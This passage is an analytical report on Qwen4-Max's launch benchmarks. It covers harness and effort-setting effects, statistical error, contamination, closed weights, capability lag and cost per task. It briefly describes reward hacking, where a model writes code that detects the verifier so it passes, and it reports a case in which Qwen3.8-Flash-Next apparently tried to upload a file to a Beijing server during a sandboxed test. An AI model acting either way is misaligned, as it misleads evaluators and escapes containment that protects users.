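The outside score for Kimi comes from Artificial Analysis, and the one for Qwen4-Max is the figure Schock reported on launch day. Both match Alibaba's figures to within rounding, so Alibaba neither raised its own score nor lowered Kimi's. On this evidence, the favourable impression in the press came from the choice of tests and rivals.

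### Whether Alibaba ran the tests itself

The agreement may be closer than two separate measurements would normally produce. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, so its scores are whole numbers of successes out of 198. All three of Alibaba's scores fit that pattern:

96/198 = 48.5%, 118/198 = 59.6% and 133/198 = 67.2%.

Only about a fifth of scores with one decimal place are possible with 198 runs, so there is less than a 1 in 100 chance that three unrelated scores would all be possible. One, two, four or five runs per task could not produce all three scores. Alibaba therefore probably either used the same design as Artificial Analysis or published Artificial Analysis's results.

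Printing them seems more likely. If repeating the whole test typically moves a score by 2.5 points, somewhat less than the maximum for 198 runs, two separate measurements would agree this closely for both Qwen4-Max and Kimi only about one time in 80. Artificial Analysis had also published its result for Kimi three weeks before the launch.

If Alibaba did publish outside results, its Terminal-Bench row is more trustworthy than an ordinary vendor-reported result. But the match would then be no evidence for the accuracy of the tests Alibaba ran itself. Those may include DeepSWE, where Qwen4-Max scored higher than Opus 5.5.

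Companies often take rivals' scores from other reports, which is reasonable if the test conditions match. The comparison can be misleading if a company tunes the settings for its own model and the rival's score comes from a different harness, effort setting or number of runs.

The DeepSWE scores of 75.7 and 74.2 are weak evidence of such a mixture. If version 1.1 has 113 tasks, like the version CodingFleet describes, the two scores can't both come from running every task the same number of times, for any number from one to five. The scores may come from different set-ups, but Alibaba may instead have used six or more runs per task, or the new version may have a different number of tasks.

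Even when a company discloses its test conditions, people tend to repeat the scores without them. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, examined the model card, or technical summary, that Elon Musk's company xAI published for Grok 4.6. According to the card's footnotes, xAI ran its own model at high effort and shows its rivals at max effort. Owen found that almost nobody who repeated the numbers mentioned this. Stan likewise gives Alibaba's scores for Qwen4-Max without the harness, effort setting or number of runs.

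### The harness and its limits

The harness can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard shows this for three models that each ran in two harnesses, Terminus 2, which Terminal-Bench's team built, and a coding tool from the company that made the model.

| Model | Score in Terminus 2 | Score in its maker's tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
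| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 ± 2.6 | 66.3 ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3 ± 2.9 | 70.7 ± 2.9 (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1 ± 2.7 | 69.7 ± 2.7 (Claude Code) | +3.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro beats Opus 4.7 by 8.3 points when both run in the Terminus 2 harness, but Opus 4.7 wins by 3.4 points when each runs in its own maker's tool. Neither comparison is wrong. Using the same harness seems fair but may suit one model better. Using each maker's own tool is closer to what each company's customers would get, but it mixes the quality of the model with that of the tool.

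The effect is also hard to predict, since Google's tool made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The difference for Opus 4.7 is within the combined margin of error (√(2.7² + 2.7²) = 3.8), so only Gemini 3 Pro's difference is clearly more than chance.

Scores can differ even when the harness is the same. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 70.04% and Opus 4.7 at 68.54%, both in Terminus 2. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which uses version 2.1, lists the same models in the same harness at 74.6% and 66.1%. Opus 4.8 leads by 1.5 points in the first list and 8.5 in the second. This difference is probably due to the version change and chance.

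The set-up also includes limits on time and computing power. When Terminal-Bench moved to version 4.0, its team changed the resources available to the agent and warned that this makes scores incomparable with those from earlier versions. A program that needs eight gigabytes of memory to compile will fail on a machine with four, however good the model's code is. In its notes on Terminal-Bench 3.0, the team had already said it planned to adjust the time limits.

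A time limit hurts slow models most. Artificial Analysis estimates that the September version of Qwen3.8-Max spends 43.3 minutes generating text for an average index task, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes for similar models. A one-hour limit would leave that model little time to recover from a wrong start. Qwen4-Max writes 39% fewer tokens per task, so some of its improvement on timed tests may come from finishing more often. That benefits users, but it doesn't mean the model can solve harder problems.

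Alibaba has tried to make its models less dependent on a particular harness. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba trained that model on many combinations of tasks, harnesses and checking programs, so that the model wouldn't learn tricks that worked in only one set-up. If Alibaba did the same for Qwen4-Max, the model should still perform fairly well in an unfamiliar harness. The close match on Terminal-Bench would support this only if Alibaba had run the test separately in its own harness.

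### Effort settings

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at max effort than at low effort, at ten times the cost. That increase moves it from below Qwen4-Max to well above it, so a company could make either model look better by choosing the effort setting.

A small difference in effort could also account for a small lead. If the score of Opus 5.5 rose evenly with each percentage increase in cost, the 23 points would come from multiplying the cost by ten, and 1.5 points would take an increase of

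10^(1.5/23) − 1 = 16%.

The figures come from the whole index, not from DeepSWE, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a 1.5-point lead means little unless both models had comparable budgets.

More effort doesn't always help so much. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test from the maker of the Cursor editor, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at high effort and 70.8% at xhigh. xAI's model card lists Grok at 26.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The comparison is uneven because Opus ran at max effort and Grok only at high, but a gain of about one point, as on CursorBench, would close little of the 17.5-point gap.

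One company's "high" effort setting may allow more reasoning than another's "max". According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, some agent tools also set or adjust a model's effort themselves, in ways that an evaluator can't correct or even see. Alibaba reported token savings for Qwen4-Max at both High and Xhigh, so the model had at least two settings. Without knowing which one Alibaba used for the launch table, or which setting Opus 5.5 had, readers can't tell whether the DeepSWE comparison was on equal terms.

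### The number of attempts

A more generous measure than the pass@1 that Artificial Analysis reports is pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task on which a model succeeds with probability *p*, and whose attempts are independent,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If Qwen4-Max had a 48.5% chance of solving each task in Terminal-Bench, allowing it three attempts per task would raise its score to 86%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, extra attempts would add nothing. The real three-attempt score must lie between 48.5% and 86%, so a reader needs to know how many attempts a company allowed before comparing scores.

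Extra attempts can also matter in practice. 一水 argues that the main attraction of Qwen4-Max is that users can afford to try again when they dislike a result. At the average costs on the Artificial Analysis index, three attempts with Qwen4-Max cost $9.81, slightly less than one with Opus 5.5. Three attempts may be better for someone who can recognise a good result immediately, such as a designer looking at a web page, but probably not for a programmer who has to spend an hour checking each one.

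Reporting only the best of several complete runs also inflates a score, as with the private versions tested on Arena. With three runs of a 66-task test, this could add as much as five points on average. Epoch AI's leaderboard similarly lists each model only with the agent tool that gave it the best score. A company that copies a rival's score from such a list gives the rival a small advantage, unless it chose its own model's best result in the same way.

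### The grader

Two testers can give the same attempt different grades if only one of them gives partial credit. Under pass-or-fail grading, a model that meets nine of ten requirements on every task scores zero, while a model that meets all ten on three tasks out of ten, and none on the rest, scores 30%. With partial credit, the first model scores 90% and the second still scores 30%.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) gives two rankings from the same benchmark. GDPx is a set of 206 tasks in eleven professional fields from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The tasks are so hard that Opus 5.5, the best model when the test came out, scored just 12%. The main ranking grades law and finance tasks as pass or fail. The second gives partial credit in those two fields, which helps to separate models that rarely complete a whole task.

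The second ranking also leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals). In those fields, safety filters sometimes stop models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting a task. Kan and colleagues consider both rankings defensible. A refusal makes a model less useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have done it.

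Refusals have also affected Terminal-Bench, whose team removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of them. If Opus 5.5 still refuses any of the remaining tasks, its score of 59.6 understates its skill in a terminal. Artificial Analysis tracks refusals separately in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

Automatic tests can be wrong too. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks by correcting instructions, environments or verifiers, the programs that check a result. Some tasks had been unreliable, and in others the instructions didn't match what the verifier checked. Each task on a 66-task test is worth about 1.5 points, so a single faulty verifier could create or erase a lead as large as Qwen4-Max's over Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE.

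When a language model grades a test, changing that model or its instructions can shift every score. Artificial Analysis indicates such changes in the names of some tests. Its coding-agent page lists "SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA", a set of 124 technical questions by Scale AI with adjusted grading, and "FrontierCode-AA 2.0", its own implementation of Cognition's benchmark. Scores from Cognition and Artificial Analysis may therefore differ even though the tasks are the same.

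### How much chance can change a score

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work they represent, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 75.7% on 100 tasks, that is 4.3 percentage points. With the 113 tasks that CodingFleet gives for DeepSWE, it is 4.0 points for Qwen4-Max and 4.1 for Opus 5.5. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the lead would be

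√(4.0² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.8 points.

The actual lead of 1.5 points is about a quarter of that. If the two models were equally good, Qwen4-Max would still lead by at least this much about 40% of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Pairing the results by task takes this into account. Suppose each model attempts each task once, Qwen4-Max alone solves *b* tasks and Opus 5.5 alone solves *c*. The tasks that both solve, or both fail, don't affect the lead, and its standard error is

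√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If the models' successes were unrelated, there would be about 42 of the 113 tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Strong models usually fail many of the same tasks, so the real number is probably lower. If it were 20, with Qwen4-Max solving 11 and Opus 5.5 solving nine, the standard error would fall to 4.0 points. If it were ten, split six to four, the standard error would be 2.8 points. In both cases, chance could easily produce Qwen4-Max's two-task lead.

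A lead of 1.5 points is about two tasks, which is too few to show that Qwen4-Max is better. Even in the most favourable case, where the models disagreed on only those two tasks and Qwen4-Max won both, it would win both a quarter of the time if each were decided by a coin toss.

Repeated runs reduce the chance variation between attempts, but they can't show how the models would do on different tasks. With one run per task, a benchmark would need about 3,600 tasks to make a 1.5-point lead twice its standard error, if the models' results differed on a fifth of the tasks. The DeepSWE result is good evidence that Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5 perform at a broadly similar level on that test, but not that Qwen4-Max is better.

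The same caution applies to results that count against Qwen4-Max. The next table gives two estimates of the standard error for each gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, assuming three runs per task. The larger estimate treats the 66 tasks as a sample of terminal work and assumes that repeated runs add no information. The smaller treats all 198 runs as independent. Neither includes the reduction in error from pairing the models' results by task.

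| Lead over Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Gap | Standard error, 66 tasks | Standard error, 198 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.7 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

Kimi's lead is more than twice the larger standard error, so Kimi is very likely better at this kind of work. Opus 5.5's lead is between 1.3 and 2.2 standard errors, so Opus 5.5 is probably better in a terminal too. But with only 66 tasks, an 11-point gap is weaker evidence than it might seem.

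### Contamination and training towards a test

Chance is equally likely to raise or lower a model's score, but contamination raises it. Public solutions that were not in the training data can also help if the harness lets the model search the internet during a run.

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI stopped using it to measure progress in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

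These faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function name that the task description never mentions, a capable model that uses another name will fail, while one that has memorised the original fix will pass. A pass on such a task may be better evidence of memory than of skill, and a higher overall score may mean that a model has memorised more of the benchmark.

Terminal-Bench has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its team removed eight tasks from version 4.0: two because their solutions had become public, two because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because of refusals. If version 3.0 had 74 tasks (the 66 that remain plus those eight), knowing both public solutions could have raised a score by at most 2.7 points.

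Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, the factual test in its index, by removing public questions and ones that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting others. Models then scored two points lower on average, and the median drop was only 0.6 points. Memorised answers can't have been adding much to most models' scores, unless the new questions happened to be easier.

Artificial Analysis also published a new set of sample questions as difficult as the private ones. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public answers.

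Training towards a test is harder to define because it need not involve leaked tasks. A company can train its model on thousands of exercises it has built in the style of Terminal-Bench. The model may become better at terminal work generally, or mainly at the kinds of problem in the benchmark. Owen points out a related problem with CursorBench, which Cursor ran on Grok 4.6 after xAI had trained the model on data from people's work in Cursor. That training could raise the score even if the data included no test tasks.

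A model can also pass a test without doing the intended work, for example by writing code that detects the verifier and returns an answer that will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Artificial Analysis now reports reward hacking by coding agents as a separate measure, alongside scores, costs and refusals.

There is no evidence that contamination, training towards a particular test or reward hacking raised Qwen4-Max's scores. Its rise of 19 points on DeepSWE in three months could have come from such training or from better coding. Its moderate score on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are public, gives no sign of special preparation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are more suspicious because it did far better on Terminal-Bench than on the private FrontierCode, but the two tests require different skills, which could explain the gap.

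An outsider could test the suspicion by writing new tasks that closely resemble DeepSWE's and running Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5 on them. If Qwen4-Max's score dropped much more than Opus 5.5's, familiarity with the original tasks would be a likely explanation.

### What closed weights prevent outsiders from checking

Researchers can run new tasks through Alibaba's service, but some other checks need the model's weights. One compares how well a model predicts a benchmark's text, measured in bits per byte, with how well it predicts new text of the same kind and difficulty. An unusually low number on the benchmark suggests that the model has seen it. Researchers with the weights can calculate bits per byte for any text, but a company that offers a model only as a service decides whether users can see the necessary probabilities.

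With the weights, outsiders could also repeat Alibaba's bits-per-byte comparison of base models on texts that Alibaba had not chosen. They can now do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro but not for Qwen4-Max-Base. Other claims about training would be hard to check even with the weights. According to Park, Alibaba says the training loss, a measure of prediction error, never rose suddenly. The published curve falls from about 1.8 to 1.04, but its horizontal axis shows only the percentage of training completed, so readers can't tell how much text the model learned from.

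With a fixed copy, two testers could be sure they had used the same model. When a model runs on its maker's servers, the company can update it, compress it to save computing power or change its hidden instructions without changing its name. Alibaba announced its September update to Qwen3.8-Max, and Artificial Analysis lists that version separately, as a proprietary model. But if Qwen4-Max scored four points lower next month, an outsider could not be sure whether chance, the harness or a change on Alibaba's servers had caused the drop.

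Closed weights also make it harder to keep a test set private. To test Qwen4-Max on FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis has to send Alibaba the task descriptions and parts of the code, though it can keep the grading rules private. Alibaba could in principle save the questions and train a later model on similar work, but nothing suggests that it has. The same applies to the main American models. If the weights can be downloaded, a tester can run the whole benchmark without showing it to the developer.

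Stan describes a case involving another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights were available. In October, the AI company Cohere said the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Someone testing Qwen4-Max could catch a similar command, because the harness runs the model's commands on the tester's side. But everything Qwen4-Max reads goes to Alibaba's service, so the tester can't fully isolate it.

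Even if Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-Max, few individual programmers could rent the hardware needed to check its scores. The model has 2.4 trillion main parameters and another 328 billion in a table for recognising short sequences of tokens. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 2.7 terabytes and fill more than 30 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Universities and testing companies could rent such a system. They could find signs of contamination, but they could seldom prove that there was none, because the weights would not reveal the training data.

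## How Qwen4-Max compares with the other models of November 2026

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max a week after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and a day before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember were also new, and Moonshot had just released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison, Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported their release on 5 November.

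The table lists the six models in order of release. For coding, it uses Arena's web-development ratings because Arena has ranked four of the six, while reports of Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results give scores for only two, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Release (2026) | Access | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Arena web-development rating, 22 November |
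|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October, weights by 5 November | Open weights and Moonshot's service | $2.00 / $10.00 | 1683 |
| Muse Ember | By 9 November | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Paid plans and API | – | 1824 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 16 November | Closed weights | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Alibaba's services and resellers | $1.50 / $4.50 | 1751 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Closed weights | – | Above 1751 |

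Arena's voters judge web pages, so these ratings cover only one kind of coding. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Carbon 60, Kimi 46, Qwen4-Max 43 and Muse Ember 36.

Fable 5.2 is as easy to get as Qwen4-Max. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic offers it on all its paid plans and through its API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model. Anthropic limits only its counterpart Mythos, which lacks Fable's safeguards, to vetted groups. Schock names two resellers of Qwen4-Max, OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway. MapleHill Labs (2026), in *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed*, lists Alibaba as the only company running the model, so the resellers don't give buyers an alternative host.

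### The lag in months

A gap in points is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how fast models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is useful here because it covers several years of models on one scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, old and new, and fits an S-shaped curve to each. If a model has an ECI of *E*, its expected score on a benchmark is roughly

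1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*E* − *d*))),

where *d* is the ECI at which a model gets half the marks and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. An easy benchmark has a low *d* and a hard one a high *d*. Two models that never took the same test can therefore still have comparable scores, as long as other models link their tests.

Epoch AI scores models in arbitrary units. In its table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without a margin of error, so Epoch AI appears to have used these two models to set the scale. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2.

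Epoch AI does not appear to have scored Qwen4-Max by early December, but it has scored Alibaba's earlier flagships. The next table compares each with the first American model to reach the same score.

| Alibaba model | Release | ECI | First American model at that level | Its release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 25 January 2025 | 133.4 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 4.4 |
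| Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | 143.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Max (preview) | 20 April 2026 | 149.3 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |

Alibaba has stayed between four and eight and a half months behind the best score, with no clear trend. The individual lags are rough, because the best score rises in jumps. Qwen3.8-Max scored only 0.2 points more than GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February. If it had scored just below GPT-5.3 Codex, its lag would have been almost a month longer. The 90% margin on Qwen3.8-Max's score is about 1.9 points either way, or seven weeks of progress at the usual rate.

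A rough ECI for Qwen4-Max can be worked out from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Qwen3.8-Max has 34 points and GPT-6 Astra 57. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an ECI of 166. If the two scales rise together between those models, the estimate for Qwen4-Max is

156.4 + (43 − 34)/(57 − 34) × (166 − 156.4) ≈ 160.

If the calculation uses Gemini 4 Argon instead of Astra, the estimate is about 162. Gemini 4 Argon has 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index and an ECI of 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

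GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), released on 23 April 2026, was the first American model to score above 160. Claude Fable 5 (162.5) followed on 9 June. On this estimate, Qwen4-Max was five to seven months behind these models when it came out, a lag similar to that of Alibaba's previous flagships.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The 34 points are for the September update of Qwen3.8-Max, while its ECI is for the August original. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. On 23 November, Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* listed that model at 142 points instead of 143.8, and the best score of any model at 173 instead of 174. Mixing scores from different months can add an error of a point or two.

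Fable 5.2 is 12 to 14 points above the estimate for Qwen4-Max. At the usual rate of progress, 14 points a year, that gap gives a longer lag of ten to twelve months. The lag is longer by this method because Fable 5.2 was well ahead of the trend. From Fable 5's 162.5 in June, the trend would have reached about 168 by 9 November, nearly six points below Fable 5.2's actual score.

Five to seven months is the better estimate for a buyer who wants to know how long ago a model first reached Qwen4-Max's level of ability. Alibaba would need closer to ten to twelve months to reach today's best score if its models improved at the usual rate.

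### Kimi's lag, and why it varies

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar lag for open-weight models, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links the 93-day figure to the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced alongside version 5 of its main index to track ability over time.

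Raschka seems to have calculated these figures by counting back from 3 December. Going back 177 days gives 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and going back 93 days gives 1 September, three days before Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first. If so, Kimi's lag was 76 days when Qwen4-Max came out. Qwen4-Max is outside Raschka's comparison because its weights are closed, but it scores below Kimi on the main index, so its lag was probably more than two and a half months. This is consistent with the estimate from the ECI.

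How far a model appears to lag depends on the choice of tests as much as its ranking does. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Fable 5.1 had led the index on 4 September, so Opus 5.5 was probably less than seven weeks old at that point. In cybersecurity, however, Mantell and Stewart put October's best open-weight model level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

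The lag in coding could also differ from the overall lag. Lee reports a version of the ECI based only on software-engineering tests, on which Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, although Astra led overall. Fable 5.1 was therefore especially strong in coding, where Alibaba claimed to have beaten it. This makes it less likely that Qwen4-Max was better than Fable 5.1 at coding in general, though Qwen4-Max could still have won on a particular test.

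### Price per token and cost per task

Qwen4-Max's output costs less than half as much per token as Kimi's, about a quarter as much as Claude Opus 5.5's and less than a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, according to 一水. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, which varies greatly between models. The next table shows list prices and the average cost per task on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. The American models ran at max effort.

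| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task | Cost relative to Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | – | $0.96 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.27 | 0.39 |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 / $4.50 | $3.27 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $3.68 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10.04 | 3.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | $13.04 | 3.99 |

Sol and Kimi have the same prices per token, but Sol costs about a third as much per task. Sol must therefore use far fewer tokens per task, unless OpenAI gives much larger discounts on repeated input.

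The same reasoning explains why Qwen4-Max is only 11% cheaper per task than Kimi. Kimi's input tokens cost 33% more than Qwen4-Max's, and its output tokens cost 122% more. Repeated input costs $0.20 per million tokens on Kimi, after the 90% discount given in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and $0.075 on Qwen4-Max. If Kimi had used the same tokens as Qwen4-Max, it would have cost at least $4.36 per task. It cost $3.68, so it must have used at least 16% fewer tokens, weighted by price. Qwen4-Max's higher token use cancels most of Alibaba's price advantage over Moonshot.

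Muse Ember is even cheaper, but it scores seven points lower than Qwen4-Max on the index. Artificial Analysis reported in November that Ember scored 36 and cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder, which scored 44. Even if Muse Wonder cost as much as Fable 5.1, Ember would cost about 26 cents a task, less than a tenth of the cost of Qwen4-Max.

The dollar amounts are for Artificial Analysis's own tasks, many of which are long. Kimi's average cost per task rose 74%, from $2.11 on version 4.3.2 of the index to $3.68 on version 5, though its prices did not change. A buyer with shorter tasks would pay less for any of these models, and the ratios between their costs could also change.

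### The price of repeated input

Qwen4-Max's lowest price applies only if the customer's software uses the cache, Alibaba's store of earlier calculations. According to *Qwen4-Max launch* (TrustList, 2026), writing text to the cache costs $1.875 per million tokens for five minutes of storage, slightly more than ordinary input, and $3 for an hour. Each later reading costs $0.075 per million.

Suppose an agent works on a program of 100,000 tokens and sends all of it to the model 20 times. At the ordinary input price, this costs

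20 × 0.1 × $1.50 = $3.00.

With the five-minute cache, if no more than five minutes pass between readings, it costs

0.1 × $1.875 + 19 × 0.1 × $0.075 = $0.33.

The five-minute cache saves money from the first time stored text is reused, and the one-hour cache from the second, because storing a million tokens for an hour adds $1.50 to the bill and each reuse saves $1.43. A harness that changes the beginning of its prompt at every step may lose the discount altogether, since providers usually match stored text from the start of the prompt. The customer could then pay several times what Artificial Analysis paid for similar work.

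Prices also vary slightly by region. TrustList lists $1.413 for input and $4.24 for output in Beijing, about 6% less than abroad.

### The cost of a successful result

Artificial Analysis's average covers every task a model attempts, including those it fails. If attempts are independent, each costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the customer keeps trying until one works, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. If a model can never solve a certain task, further attempts add to the cost without producing a success.

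For terminal work, this reverses the order of Qwen4-Max and Kimi. With their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores and their average costs on the whole index, the results are

$3.27 / 0.48 = $6.81 for Qwen4-Max, and $3.68 / 0.67 = $5.49 for Kimi.

Kimi is about a fifth cheaper per success, though terminal tasks may cost more or less than the index average.

FrontierCode 2.0 allows a similar comparison with GPT-6.1 Terra, which scored 42% on it. Terra costs $0.96 an attempt, or about $2.29 for each change that a maintainer would accept. Qwen4-Max costs an average of $3.27 an attempt, so unless its attempts on FrontierCode cost much less than that, it would be more expensive than Terra even if every attempt succeeded.

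Someone also has to check each result. If checking costs *h* per attempt, the expected cost of a success becomes (*c* + *h*)/*p*. Opus 5.5 costs about three times as much per attempt as Qwen4-Max but solves more terminal tasks, 59.6% against 48.5% in Alibaba's table. The two cost the same per success when checking costs about $26 per attempt, or half an hour for a programmer paid $52 an hour. Opus 5.5 is cheaper if checking takes longer than that, while Qwen4-Max is cheaper if a person can see at a glance whether the result is good or automatic tests do the checking.

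### Developments to early December

Alibaba's list prices do not seem to have changed after the launch, but some early users saw their bills change. TrustList gave 25 November as the end of the preview for Token Plan subscribers. Two days later, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing* that Alibaba had retired the preview and now charged the standard Qwen4-Max rate for requests that used the preview's ID. He advised subscribers to compare their credits per task before and after the switch. TrustList warned against assuming that the preview and the general release behave alike, so tests of the preview are weak evidence about the model now on sale.

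By 1 December, Artificial Analysis was recommending Qwen4-Max in place of Qwen3.8-Max, which it now tests less often. It gave the median index score of models comparable to Qwen3.8-Max as 44. For a closed model, the comparison group includes open and closed models in the same price range, with or without reasoning. Artificial Analysis calculates the price from a mix of three input tokens to one output token. On that mix, Qwen4-Max costs

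(3 × $1.50 + $4.50) / 4 = $2.25 per million tokens,

which puts it in the same group as its predecessor, for models above $1. Its launch score of 43 is therefore about average for its price range, although the index had moved from version 5.0.1 to 5.0.2 in the meantime.

The smaller open Qwen4 models that Alibaba promised at the launch do not appear to have come out by early December. Until they do, customers who want to run an Alibaba model on their own computers have to use an older one, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which Schock mentions.

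### Which buyers Qwen4-Max suits

On these figures, GPT-6.1 Sol is the better choice for general work through an API, because it scores higher on the index and costs much less per task. A buyer who already uses Qwen3.8-Max has a reason to choose Qwen4-Max instead, because upgrading brings better results at a third of the current cost and requires few changes to the surrounding software.

Qwen4-Max is also a sound choice for making web pages, slides and spreadsheets, where it ranks high in outside votes and the customer can judge the result immediately. These jobs often need one long answer instead of dozens of steps, so its low output price matters more. Sol's output costs 2.2 times as much per token, so Qwen4-Max is cheaper unless it writes more than 2.2 times as much. 一水 describes one user's test in which Qwen4-Max rebuilt a scene from *Toy Story* in 3D blocks for about an eleventh of what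 Opus 5.5 cost. Opus 5.5's output price is only 4.4 times as high, so Qwen4-Max probably also wrote much less for that scene. Sol's web-development rating is close to Qwen4-Max's, so a buyer would need to try several typical requests on both.

The cheap cache also suits a service that answers many questions about the same long document. With a 200,000-token manual in the cache, a 1,000-token answer costs about two cents with Qwen4-Max and five with Kimi. Most of that cost is for rereading the manual. Muse Ember is likely to be much cheaper for large numbers of simple requests without a long document.

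For a company that wants a Chinese model, the choice between Qwen4-Max and Kimi is closer. Vals AI put Qwen4-Max slightly ahead on professional work, 63.20% to 62.52% according to Schock, and Arena's voters preferred the web pages it made. Kimi is the better choice for agents that configure servers or repair software from the command line. Kimi also suits organisations that must keep their data on their own machines or need a version that will not change, provided they can afford the hardware. Schock advises anyone processing personal data with Qwen4-Max to first check Alibaba's data protection and where its servers are.

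Qwen4-Max is a poor choice for the hardest work, such as scientific research or large changes to important software, where a wrong result costs far more than the tokens. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are stronger candidates, but they need supervision too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
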